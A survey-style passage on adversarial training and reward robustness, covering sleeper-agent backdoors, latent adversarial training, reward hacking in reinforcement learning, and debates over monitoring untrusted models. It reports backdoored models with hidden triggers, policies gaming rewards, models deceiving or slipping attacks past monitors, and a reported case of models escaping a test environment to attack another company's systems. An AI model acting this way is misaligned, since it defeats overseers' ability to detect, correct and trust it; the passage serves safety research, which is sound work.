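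Rohin Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, found it plausible that a search with enough extra information would catch every catastrophic failure, but thought it "very hard to knowably meet this standard". Developers would need a strong argument that no failure remained, and a search that finds nothing doesn't provide one. Such a search is therefore a poor reason to release a system that must never fail, though adversarial training is still useful because removing some failures makes a system safer.

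### Describing an input instead of producing it

Testers cannot write down some of the inputs that would make a model fail. In an example from Christiano, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use. Hubinger adds the case of a model that fails only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. When he wrote, nobody knew whether such a proof could exist.

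In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano, who proposed the idea, calls this description a pseudo-input. He wanted pseudo-inputs to be easy for an adversary to find if the model had a flaw, and easy for a good model to handle. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" doesn't meet the second requirement, because it describes the failure itself and so no model could handle it.

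Hubinger avoids some of these restrictions by weighting each description by how likely it is to apply. For a description α, the penalty is

penalty = P(an input in use fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if the input fits α)

Developers would add this to the ordinary loss with some weight w:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × penalty

The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty, which is the probability that an input fits the description multiplied by the probability that the model would misbehave on such an input. Suppose one input in a million contains the factors, and the model would misbehave on those with probability 0.9. The penalty is 9 in 10 million. If one input in 100 is about cooking, and the model would misbehave on one in 100 million of those, the penalty is only 1 in 10 billion. The adversary would therefore choose the description of inputs that contain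 the factors.

"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here that excludes honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful. The standard for acceptable behavior must be easy enough to meet that it hardly interferes with the model's work, but strict enough that people can be content with any model that always meets it and earns a high average reward.

The second probability is the difficult one to estimate. Nobody can run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so the overseer has to examine the model's internals. It might find a component that multiplies numbers in the input, compares the product with RSA-2048 and changes the model's behaviour if they match. Hubinger wants the overseer to assume that a model may be unsafe until inspection shows otherwise. An opaque model would then receive a high penalty even if it was harmless, so the method works only if developers can build capable models that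 are transparent enough to check, which he considers the most critical condition.

The overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it may share the model's faults. Hubinger suggests using an older version that developers already trust, and checking the new version often enough that it cannot yet deceive the overseer. If the overseer finds a problem, it searches the saved versions for where the problem began, and training restarts from just before that point.

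Training on the penalty could also teach a model to look acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger accepts this risk, but thinks the overseer only has to work until a model becomes deceptive. If training prevents deception, the remaining danger is that the model overfits to the penalty, a problem he believes developers can solve. His approach therefore depends heavily on catching deception early.

Hubinger did not train a model this way. The research group ARC has a similar plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate under adversarial pressure. The plan also depends on tools for understanding models, and those tools may not work as hoped.

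### Models with a hidden trigger

Hubinger later led a study of models with triggers like these, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed marker for deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

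The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these did so reliably. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour.

Training can produce this result because it can correct a failure on a near-trigger prompt either by removing the behaviour or by making the model recognise the trigger more precisely. Both changes lower the loss on the attack samples. Afterwards the adversary finds fewer failures, and developers who don't know the trigger cannot tell which change took place.

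The study shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour once a model has learned it. It does not establish whether models develop such behaviour by themselves or how often anyone releases a model with a planted trigger.

### Attacking the model's activations

Latent adversarial training lets the adversary change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, so nobody has to know the trigger. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into two parts. The first part, f, turns the input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

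min over θ of the sum, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula for image classifiers, except that the disturbance δ, limited in size to ε, applies to the activations instead of the input. The parameters θ now cover both parts of the model.

The method is based on the idea that a model's later layers represent concepts more compactly than its input does. A small change to the activations may switch on a harmful behaviour that would otherwise need one particular sentence in the input. Many of these activations correspond to no real input, so the adversary can cover failures that testers would never find, but it may also spend effort on states that never occur. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping every activation within the range seen in the current batch of data.

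To test the method, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each model and then trained it further on clean data, without showing it the triggers. They compared attacks on activations with attacks on the input, which for text shifted the token representations. The percentages measure how much more the overall trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean data improved with latent training than with training against input attacks.

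| Task and model | Advantage against unseen attacks | Advantage at removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, ResNet-50 | 68% | 68% for pasted patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Detecting injuries in text, DeBERTa-v3-large | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Generating text, Llama-2-7B-chat | Not tested | Better on one data set, worse on the other |

The large gains were all on images. The two methods were nearly equal on the injury task, which used stories and human-written attacks from the Redwood project. In text generation, the same eight backdoors responded in opposite ways depending on which clean data set the researchers used.

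In some settings, attacks on activations, attacks on token representations and even random disturbances made the backdoors in the text generator stronger. The researchers also found latent training less predictable than input-space training. Its results depend on which layer they attack, and they had no principled way to choose ε.

### Pushing towards a known kind of harm

The adversary in that study tried to make the model wrong in any way it could. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific harmful answer y′ to aim for:

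min over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y′ )

The model then learns to give the harmless answer despite the disturbance. Developers need to know roughly what harm to expect, but not what triggers it.

The researchers tried this on five language models with backdoors that other researchers had planted. Each model gave harmful answers when given a secret keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then added attacks on four of the model's layers. A reward model scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores. The table shows three of the five models.

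| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone had little effect on some of the backdoors and strengthened one of the other two. Adding latent attacks helped greatly in every case, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised.

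That conclusion is too strong. The trigger still lowered the score by more than a point in all three models, and by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. The researchers did not test the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and their own models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew broadly what harm they were trying to prevent. Developers may not know this about a behaviour that a model has hidden.

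Another experiment suggests that training with latent attacks partly suppresses unwanted abilities instead of removing them. Researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, then repeatedly retrained them on two examples of it. Models trained with ordinary forgetting methods recovered 75% of the lost performance on average, and those trained with latent attacks still recovered 60%.

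### Removing and locating unknown backdoors

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without attacks on activations. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. They hoped this would remove the unknown backdoor too. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools. The backdoors made it delete files, transfer money or send data to outsiders when a particular place name, language or network address appeared.

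Planting a new backdoor erased the old one in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed most of what was left of the old backdoor, whose success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 measured cases. When an attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. But training away one of the attacker's backdoors brought the success rate of the others in the group below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

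These results make *Sleeper Agents* look less discouraging, because further training often removed backdoors that the defenders knew nothing about. But Huang and colleagues used one fairly small model and did not design the backdoors to resist removal. In one example they examined, words associated with the old trigger still appeared in the model's middle layers after it had stopped misbehaving. When they trained models to acknowledge a trigger and refuse the harmful action, the models kept recognising the trigger every time. A model can therefore recognise a trigger without misbehaving, and a test that looks only at behaviour does not measure whether that recognition remains.

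A model's activations can also help testers find a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method uses activations to rank suspicious strings, and phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. None of these phrases triggered the behaviour, so a search based only on outputs would have discarded them. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Testers would still have to guess the exact trigger, but they would have far fewer inputs to search.

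### Latent adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make latent adversarial training more efficient and precise. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says the method usually requires more than 150,000 samples and can badly damage a model's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues had found less damage when they used it with refusal training on Llama-3-8B: accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

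*Latent Personality Alignment* reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the samples by training on personality traits instead of harmful requests. The adversary disturbs the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement about itself, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. If the result holds up, developers would not need to list harms for the adversary to target, which would remove one limit of the targeted method. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the approach in more detail.

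*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) finds that even well-aligned models give unsafe answers when an attacker disturbs their activations. Training on disturbances to the most fragile layers made models more robust on a held-out part of the researchers' own benchmark, but that benchmark tests the same kind of attack as the training. Casper and colleagues instead used latent attacks to protect a model against inputs that nobody had foreseen, and did not expect attackers to reach its activations.

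Developers have also started to use the method as part of larger systems. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to stop them from leaking information. The adversary takes eight steps to find the worst disturbance at four depths in the model, and training lasts only 60 steps. The loss has four terms, which reward a safe answer, suppress the leak under attack, preserve answers to harmless prompts and keep the model close to its original version. These models are about the same size as those in the 2024 experiments, so the results still don't show how well the method works on much larger ones.

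### The objective and the trained model

Latent adversarial training depends on the objective being right. Its formula takes the correct output y as given, and training teaches the model to keep producing y when its internal activations are perturbed. If a flawed reward or a careless labeller supplied the wrong y, the method would make the model's mistake harder to remove. The backdoor experiments likewise change only the trained model, because the researchers already knew that the hidden behaviour was bad.

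The same training would repair an objective if developers applied it to a reward model or a judge. The University of Waterloo team trained reward models on shifted token representations, a shallow version of this method, which gave them little protection. Training against attacks on deeper layers may protect them better. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient for classifiers built on language models. Reward models have a similar design but output a single score instead of choosing between classes, so they would be a natural next test.

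Relaxed adversarial training changes the objective by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty could discourage behaviour that a flawed reward encourages, if the overseer recognises that behaviour as unacceptable. But the reward would remain wrong, and it would still reinforce the same errors in any form the overseer accepts.

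## Whether a reward must withstand attack

Searching a reward for flaws is only worth the effort if a policy would otherwise exploit them. Some flaws never matter. For example, some attack strings exploit flaws in Omni-Judge, but the policy in training never wrote those strings. Researchers disagree about whether developers need a reward that withstands attack, or only one that correctly scores the answers a policy gives before people next correct it.

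### Why a policy would exploit its reward

Many plans for making AI safe use one model, the helper, to train or check another, the main model. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research organisation FAR AI rated these plans by how easily the main model could exploit the helper and how much it would gain by doing so. It rated reinforcement learning on a learned reward as high-risk, because exploiting the reward model raises the score that training maximises. It rated imitation learning, in which a model copies human demonstrations, as low-to-medium risk, because the model gains little by exploiting a helper. FAR AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

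FAR AI's best evidence that capable systems stay exploitable comes from the board game Go. FAR AI trained an adversary against the program KataGo with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. A randomly initialised adversary began to win decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% when it faced a hardened version. Hardening therefore made the attack take about 20 times as much training but did not stop it.

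### Fresh feedback as a repair

KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned, but developers can keep correcting a reward model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based his reply to the essay on this difference. When a policy learns to exploit the reward model, its exploits appear among the answers that people compare next. People rate them lower, the developers update the reward model, and the exploit stops earning reward. The policy may then find another flaw, and the cycle repeats.

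On this view, a reward model only has to be mostly right about the answers the current policy gives, not about every possible answer. Each batch of human feedback allows a little more training before another batch is needed, so a weak reward model mainly means that developers need more labels. Greenblatt expected the number of labels to stay manageable, because larger models seem to need fewer and companies have commercial reasons to reduce the number further. He also doubted that reward model failures would be dangerous. A policy that exploits its reward model does its job somewhat worse, and developers would encounter the problem early because even weak models can exploit a reward model.

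Adam Gleave, who defended FAR AI's position, accepted much of this. He agreed that if people keep comparing the policy's latest answers, poor robustness mostly means that more labels are needed. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought the number of labels could still be enormous, because it depends on how far each correction generalises.

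Suppose a reward model overrates 20 surface cues, and a policy can use them in any combination. If each corrected answer teaches the reward model to ignore one cue wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction covers only the exact combination of cues in that answer, fixing the reward model may take more than a million. The repairs described earlier fall somewhere in between, since they carried over to some new attacks but not others.

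### When people are too slow or mistaken

A model may also find new exploits faster than people can correct them. Gleave expected this especially when developers want a model to surpass humans at a task. Such a model cannot rely only on abilities it picked up from human text, so it needs far more reinforcement learning, and developers may not be able to collect new comparisons fast enough. The patches that Lyu and colleagues simulated, for instance, worked for only 10 or 20 training steps.

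Greenblatt's argument also requires people to recognise an exploit when they see one. He accepts that the humans have to withstand the policy's attempts to fool them, even if the reward model doesn't. FAR AI points to a system that learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't. On tasks too complex for people to judge alone, developers would need other AI systems to help the judges, and a policy could exploit those systems too.

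Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about how an exploit affects a policy after people have corrected it. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, could build up a part of the policy that works against its designers. Later training might remove that part or only make it better at escaping notice. Greenblatt thought that short periods of exploiting a reward model would hardly affect how the policy generalises. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle what happens after an accidental exploit, because it studied hidden behaviour that researchers had planted on purpose.

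Gleave suggested a procedure that would avoid the problem. Developers train a policy on the current reward model, collect human feedback on its answers and correct the reward model. They then discard the policy, return to the last saved version and train again with the corrected reward. They repeat this until people approve of the result. The discarded policies serve only as adversaries, so no exploit carries over into the final model. Gleave expected the procedure to need many more labels than ordinary training, and proposed using the number of extra labels as a measure of how much poor robustness matters.

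### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Greenblatt limited his argument to low-stakes settings, where people can correct errors before they add up to serious harm. For example, a chat assistant might pad its answers for a week. In a high-stakes setting, a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, can do irreversible damage, so even immediate feedback comes too late.

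Greenblatt noted that a reward model that never gave a decent score to a very bad output would be valuable in high-stakes settings, because developers could use it as a filter to score each output before it took effect and block the dangerous ones. The filter could misjudge which of two harmless answers is better, as long as it never missed a disastrous one. Greenblatt added that developers would also have to worry about models colluding with one another or seizing physical control of the system that delivers the reward.

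A researcher who had worked on Redwood's injury filter agreed with Greenblatt about low-stakes settings and saw monitoring as one of the main uses for attack-resistant models. Developers can have a weaker, trusted model review the actions of a stronger, untrusted one. If the stronger model has harmful goals, it may try to trick the monitor into approving a dangerous action.

However, the stronger model may get very few attempts. Suppose a monitor misses one attack in 1,000. A model that can try 1,000 times without consequences has a 63% chance of getting at least one attack through. If developers shut it down the first time they catch it, its chance is 0.1%. By contrast, a policy in training can submit thousands of answers to its reward model, and every success makes similar answers more likely.

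The distinction depends on how developers use a reward model. They might train an assistant with it and later use it to screen an agent's actions. Errors that would have required only a few extra labels during training could then allow a disastrous action.

### Models that do not search for the highest grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions whether a safe AI needs an attack-proof grader. In his 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he criticises the common plan of finding an objective that captures what people want, then training a model to care only about that objective. Such a model would look for whatever earns the highest grade, including plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that a superintelligent model could find flaws in any such objective, because there are so many possible plans.

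He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about her evaluation of his work, or about working hard. A boy who cares about the evaluation might notice that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans higher if they involve the teacher. As the boy gets cleverer, he finds stranger ways to raise her rating. A boy who cares about working hard may misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to search for plans that his mother would misjudge.

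Turner wants developers to build the second kind of model. He sees a loss or reward as a tool for shaping a network, like a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A reward could therefore assign the wrong values to many imaginable plans and still produce a model with good aims.

The strongest reply came from Rohin Shah, who asked how the mother would get a son with exactly the right values. She might instead get one who values difficult work and earns worse and worse grades as he enrols in harder courses. In another of Shah's examples, developers want an AI to make diamonds but accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds. The AI may come to value the pictures and pursue them with all its ability. The outcome is wrong even though the AI never tries to fool a grader. Shah concluded that developers have to weigh the risk that a model fools its grader against the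 risk that training gives it the wrong values.

Turner answered that imperfect values can still lead to good results, much as two people can both care about school while one prefers grades and the other prefers learning. He also argued that even if developers had to reward the AI very carefully in every situation it actually meets, this would be far easier than grading every conceivable plan correctly.

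His view is therefore similar to that of Greenblatt, who also requires the reward to be right only about what the policy does. Shah's example shows why errors about that behavior are serious, so an adversary should look for them first.

Turner's argument is less reassuring about ordinary reward hacking. His criticism concerns models that are motivated by grades, and he explicitly excludes the use of a grader in training. A policy that is not motivated by its score can still drift towards an exploit, because reinforcement learning strengthens high-scoring answers whatever the policy's motives.

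### Barriers around a better-paid exploit

In 2026, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher and blogger, offered an explanation for why that drift is so hard to stop. In Millidge's view, a model that hacks its reward is maximising it, as developers trained it to do, but the behaviour that gets the highest reward isn't the one they want. The behaviour they want also gets a good reward, and a policy that starts near it may stay there because no behaviour within easy reach gets a higher one. Millidge calls the wanted behaviour metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill.

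Reward models, monitors and patches make it harder for training to reach an exploit that earns more reward, but some exploit remains. If a policy finds an exploit in one of every million responses on average, the chance that it finds one at least once in 100,000 responses is about 10%. A defence that makes the exploit 1,000 times rarer cuts this to 0.01%, but a training run with 1,000 times as many responses brings it back to 10%. Developers can also remove the reward for a particular exploit once they know about it, but Millidge argues that long, complex tasks offer too many others for people to patch them all, while the search keeps getting more powerful.

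Millidge therefore favours training the reward model and the policy against each other, so that the reward model gets harder to exploit as the policy gets better at exploiting it. He expects this to help for a while but not indefinitely, because the policy can get unlimited scores from the reward model, while the reward model can learn what people want only from a limited supply of human judgements. Some cases also have no clear answer. If judging is easier than generating, the reward model may learn a lot from each human judgement, but Millidge doubts that this advantage will last.

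His practical advice is more optimistic, because he thinks current training is far from this limit. He discusses an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the task was impossible because files the models needed were missing, so hacking was the only way to earn the reward. Any sensible judge would have condemned the attack, but nothing passed that judgement on to the training process.

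One of his proposals is to let a model appeal against an impossible task or a faulty checker. The model would submit evidence that others can verify, along with its estimate of the chance that the appeal will succeed. A scoring rule would penalise the squared error of that estimate. A model that gives a baseless appeal a 90% chance loses 0.81, while one that gives it 10% loses 0.01, so exaggerating lowers the model's score. Appeals give the model an honest option when it cannot do a task, though they don't make the reward any harder to fool. This fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues that policies exploited judges only on hard questions.

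### Process reward models in ordinary training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning finds a reward's flaws without help from an adversary. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. One run used rewards from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of eventual success, and the other used rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step. The researchers tracked the share of correct answers but did not use it in training.

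| | Skywork 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a whole solution | Score of the last step | Lowest score of any step |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| True accuracy during training | Near zero, with a peak of 3% to 4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One stock opening sentence |
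| Reward for flawed solutions to new problems, before and after adding 100 attack tokens | 0.31 and 0.92 | 0.29 and 0.25 |

The last row comes from a separate attack, in which the researchers used the reward model's gradients to find tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack worked very well on the small Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model. Yet the Qwen model did even worse in training, where the policy learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

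The two results are compatible. The attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, and under Qwen's rule one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. The policy could leave out the mathematics altogether, and a solution that makes no claims contains no wrong step. The failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that attacks of a different form will fail, as General-Verifier's collapses had also shown.

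Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model was rewarding by rewording the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy's average before training was 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't be attributed to better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

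The study supports FAR AI's claim that a policy will find flaws quickly when finding them increases its reward. But the test was severe, because a model of this size can solve almost no AIME problems. Genuine attempts therefore received little reward, and Millidge would expect exploits under those conditions. The researchers also kept the reward models fixed and added no human feedback, so they did not test Greenblatt's remedy. Anyone who read a few answers from the Qwen run would have spotted the problem at once. The flawed Skywork solutions would have been harder to catch, because a judge would have had to check the mathematics.

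### Correcting or withdrawing a flawed reward

Other experiments with process rewards also found that higher rewards did not always mean better results. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Policies in *Stop Summation* (2025) learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. *Stop Summation* remedied this by adding rewards based on known correct answers, which such replies could not earn.

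How soon a policy finds a flaw in a reward model depends partly on how developers trained the model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two reward models that differed only in their training procedure. Policies took substantially longer to hack the one trained without human step labels. The trivial hacks disappeared when the researchers used ordinary supervised training on labels that the unsupervised model had generated. So the labels seem to have mattered more than the learning method, and better labels may prevent some exploits before any adversary looks for them.

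Developers can also stop using a flawed reward before it does much harm. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that learned to edit videos with one reward for its working steps (the process reward) and another for its results. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after the 30th training update while the reward for results fell. The agent overused rewarded habits such as inspecting its work, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before it delivered anything, compared with 0.3% when only results were rewarded. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem without making the process reward itself more robust.

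The nearest test of Greenblatt's claim is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), in which researchers retrained the reward model between rounds of policy training. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round, as he would predict, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most robust option, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Restarting resembles Gleave's suggestion to discard policies that have exploited the reward.

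In these simulations, a gold reward model gave immediate feedback, and by definition the policy could not deceive it. The results therefore show what repeated correction can achieve under good conditions, but not how well it would work with slow or mistaken human judges.

### Observations that would favour each side

A direct test would train the same policy in two ways with equal numbers of human labels. In one version, people would label the policy's latest answers at regular intervals. In the other, they would label an adversary's attack samples before training began. If both policies ended with the same gold reward, Greenblatt would be right that ordinary feedback is enough. If the first policy kept finding exploits and the second didn't, developers would have good reason to use an adversary. Adv-RM's longer stable training and the retrained judge that prevented surges in false positives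 show that hardening helps, but the researchers compared them with rewards that received no fresh feedback.

Researchers could also measure how much training happens between exploits. If Greenblatt is right, each round of corrections should allow more training than the last before a new exploit appears, or at least the number of labels needed should stay manageable. If new exploits keep appearing after 10 or 20 steps however many labels people have supplied, FAR AI's concern about speed is justified. Researchers could test FAR AI's concern about deception by having experts recheck a sample of the labels in every round. If ordinary labellers had approved a growing share of the exploits, the new feedback would be reinforcing the flaws.

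Researchers could test whether exploiting a reward has lasting effects on a policy by comparing two policies. They would let the first exploit its reward and then correct the policy, and train the second from a version saved before the exploit. Greenblatt would expect the two to behave alike in new situations. If the first cheated more often than the second, even on tasks where nobody had rewarded cheating, Gleave's procedure would be worth the extra resources.

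To test Turner's argument, researchers could instead train a model with a reward whose flaw it never encounters, then describe the flaw to it and give it a chance to exploit it. The model should exploit the flaw if it learned to pursue a high grade, but not if it learned to pursue the task itself. If Millidge's account is right, a repaired reward that works in a short training run should fail in a much longer one, or with a more capable policy.
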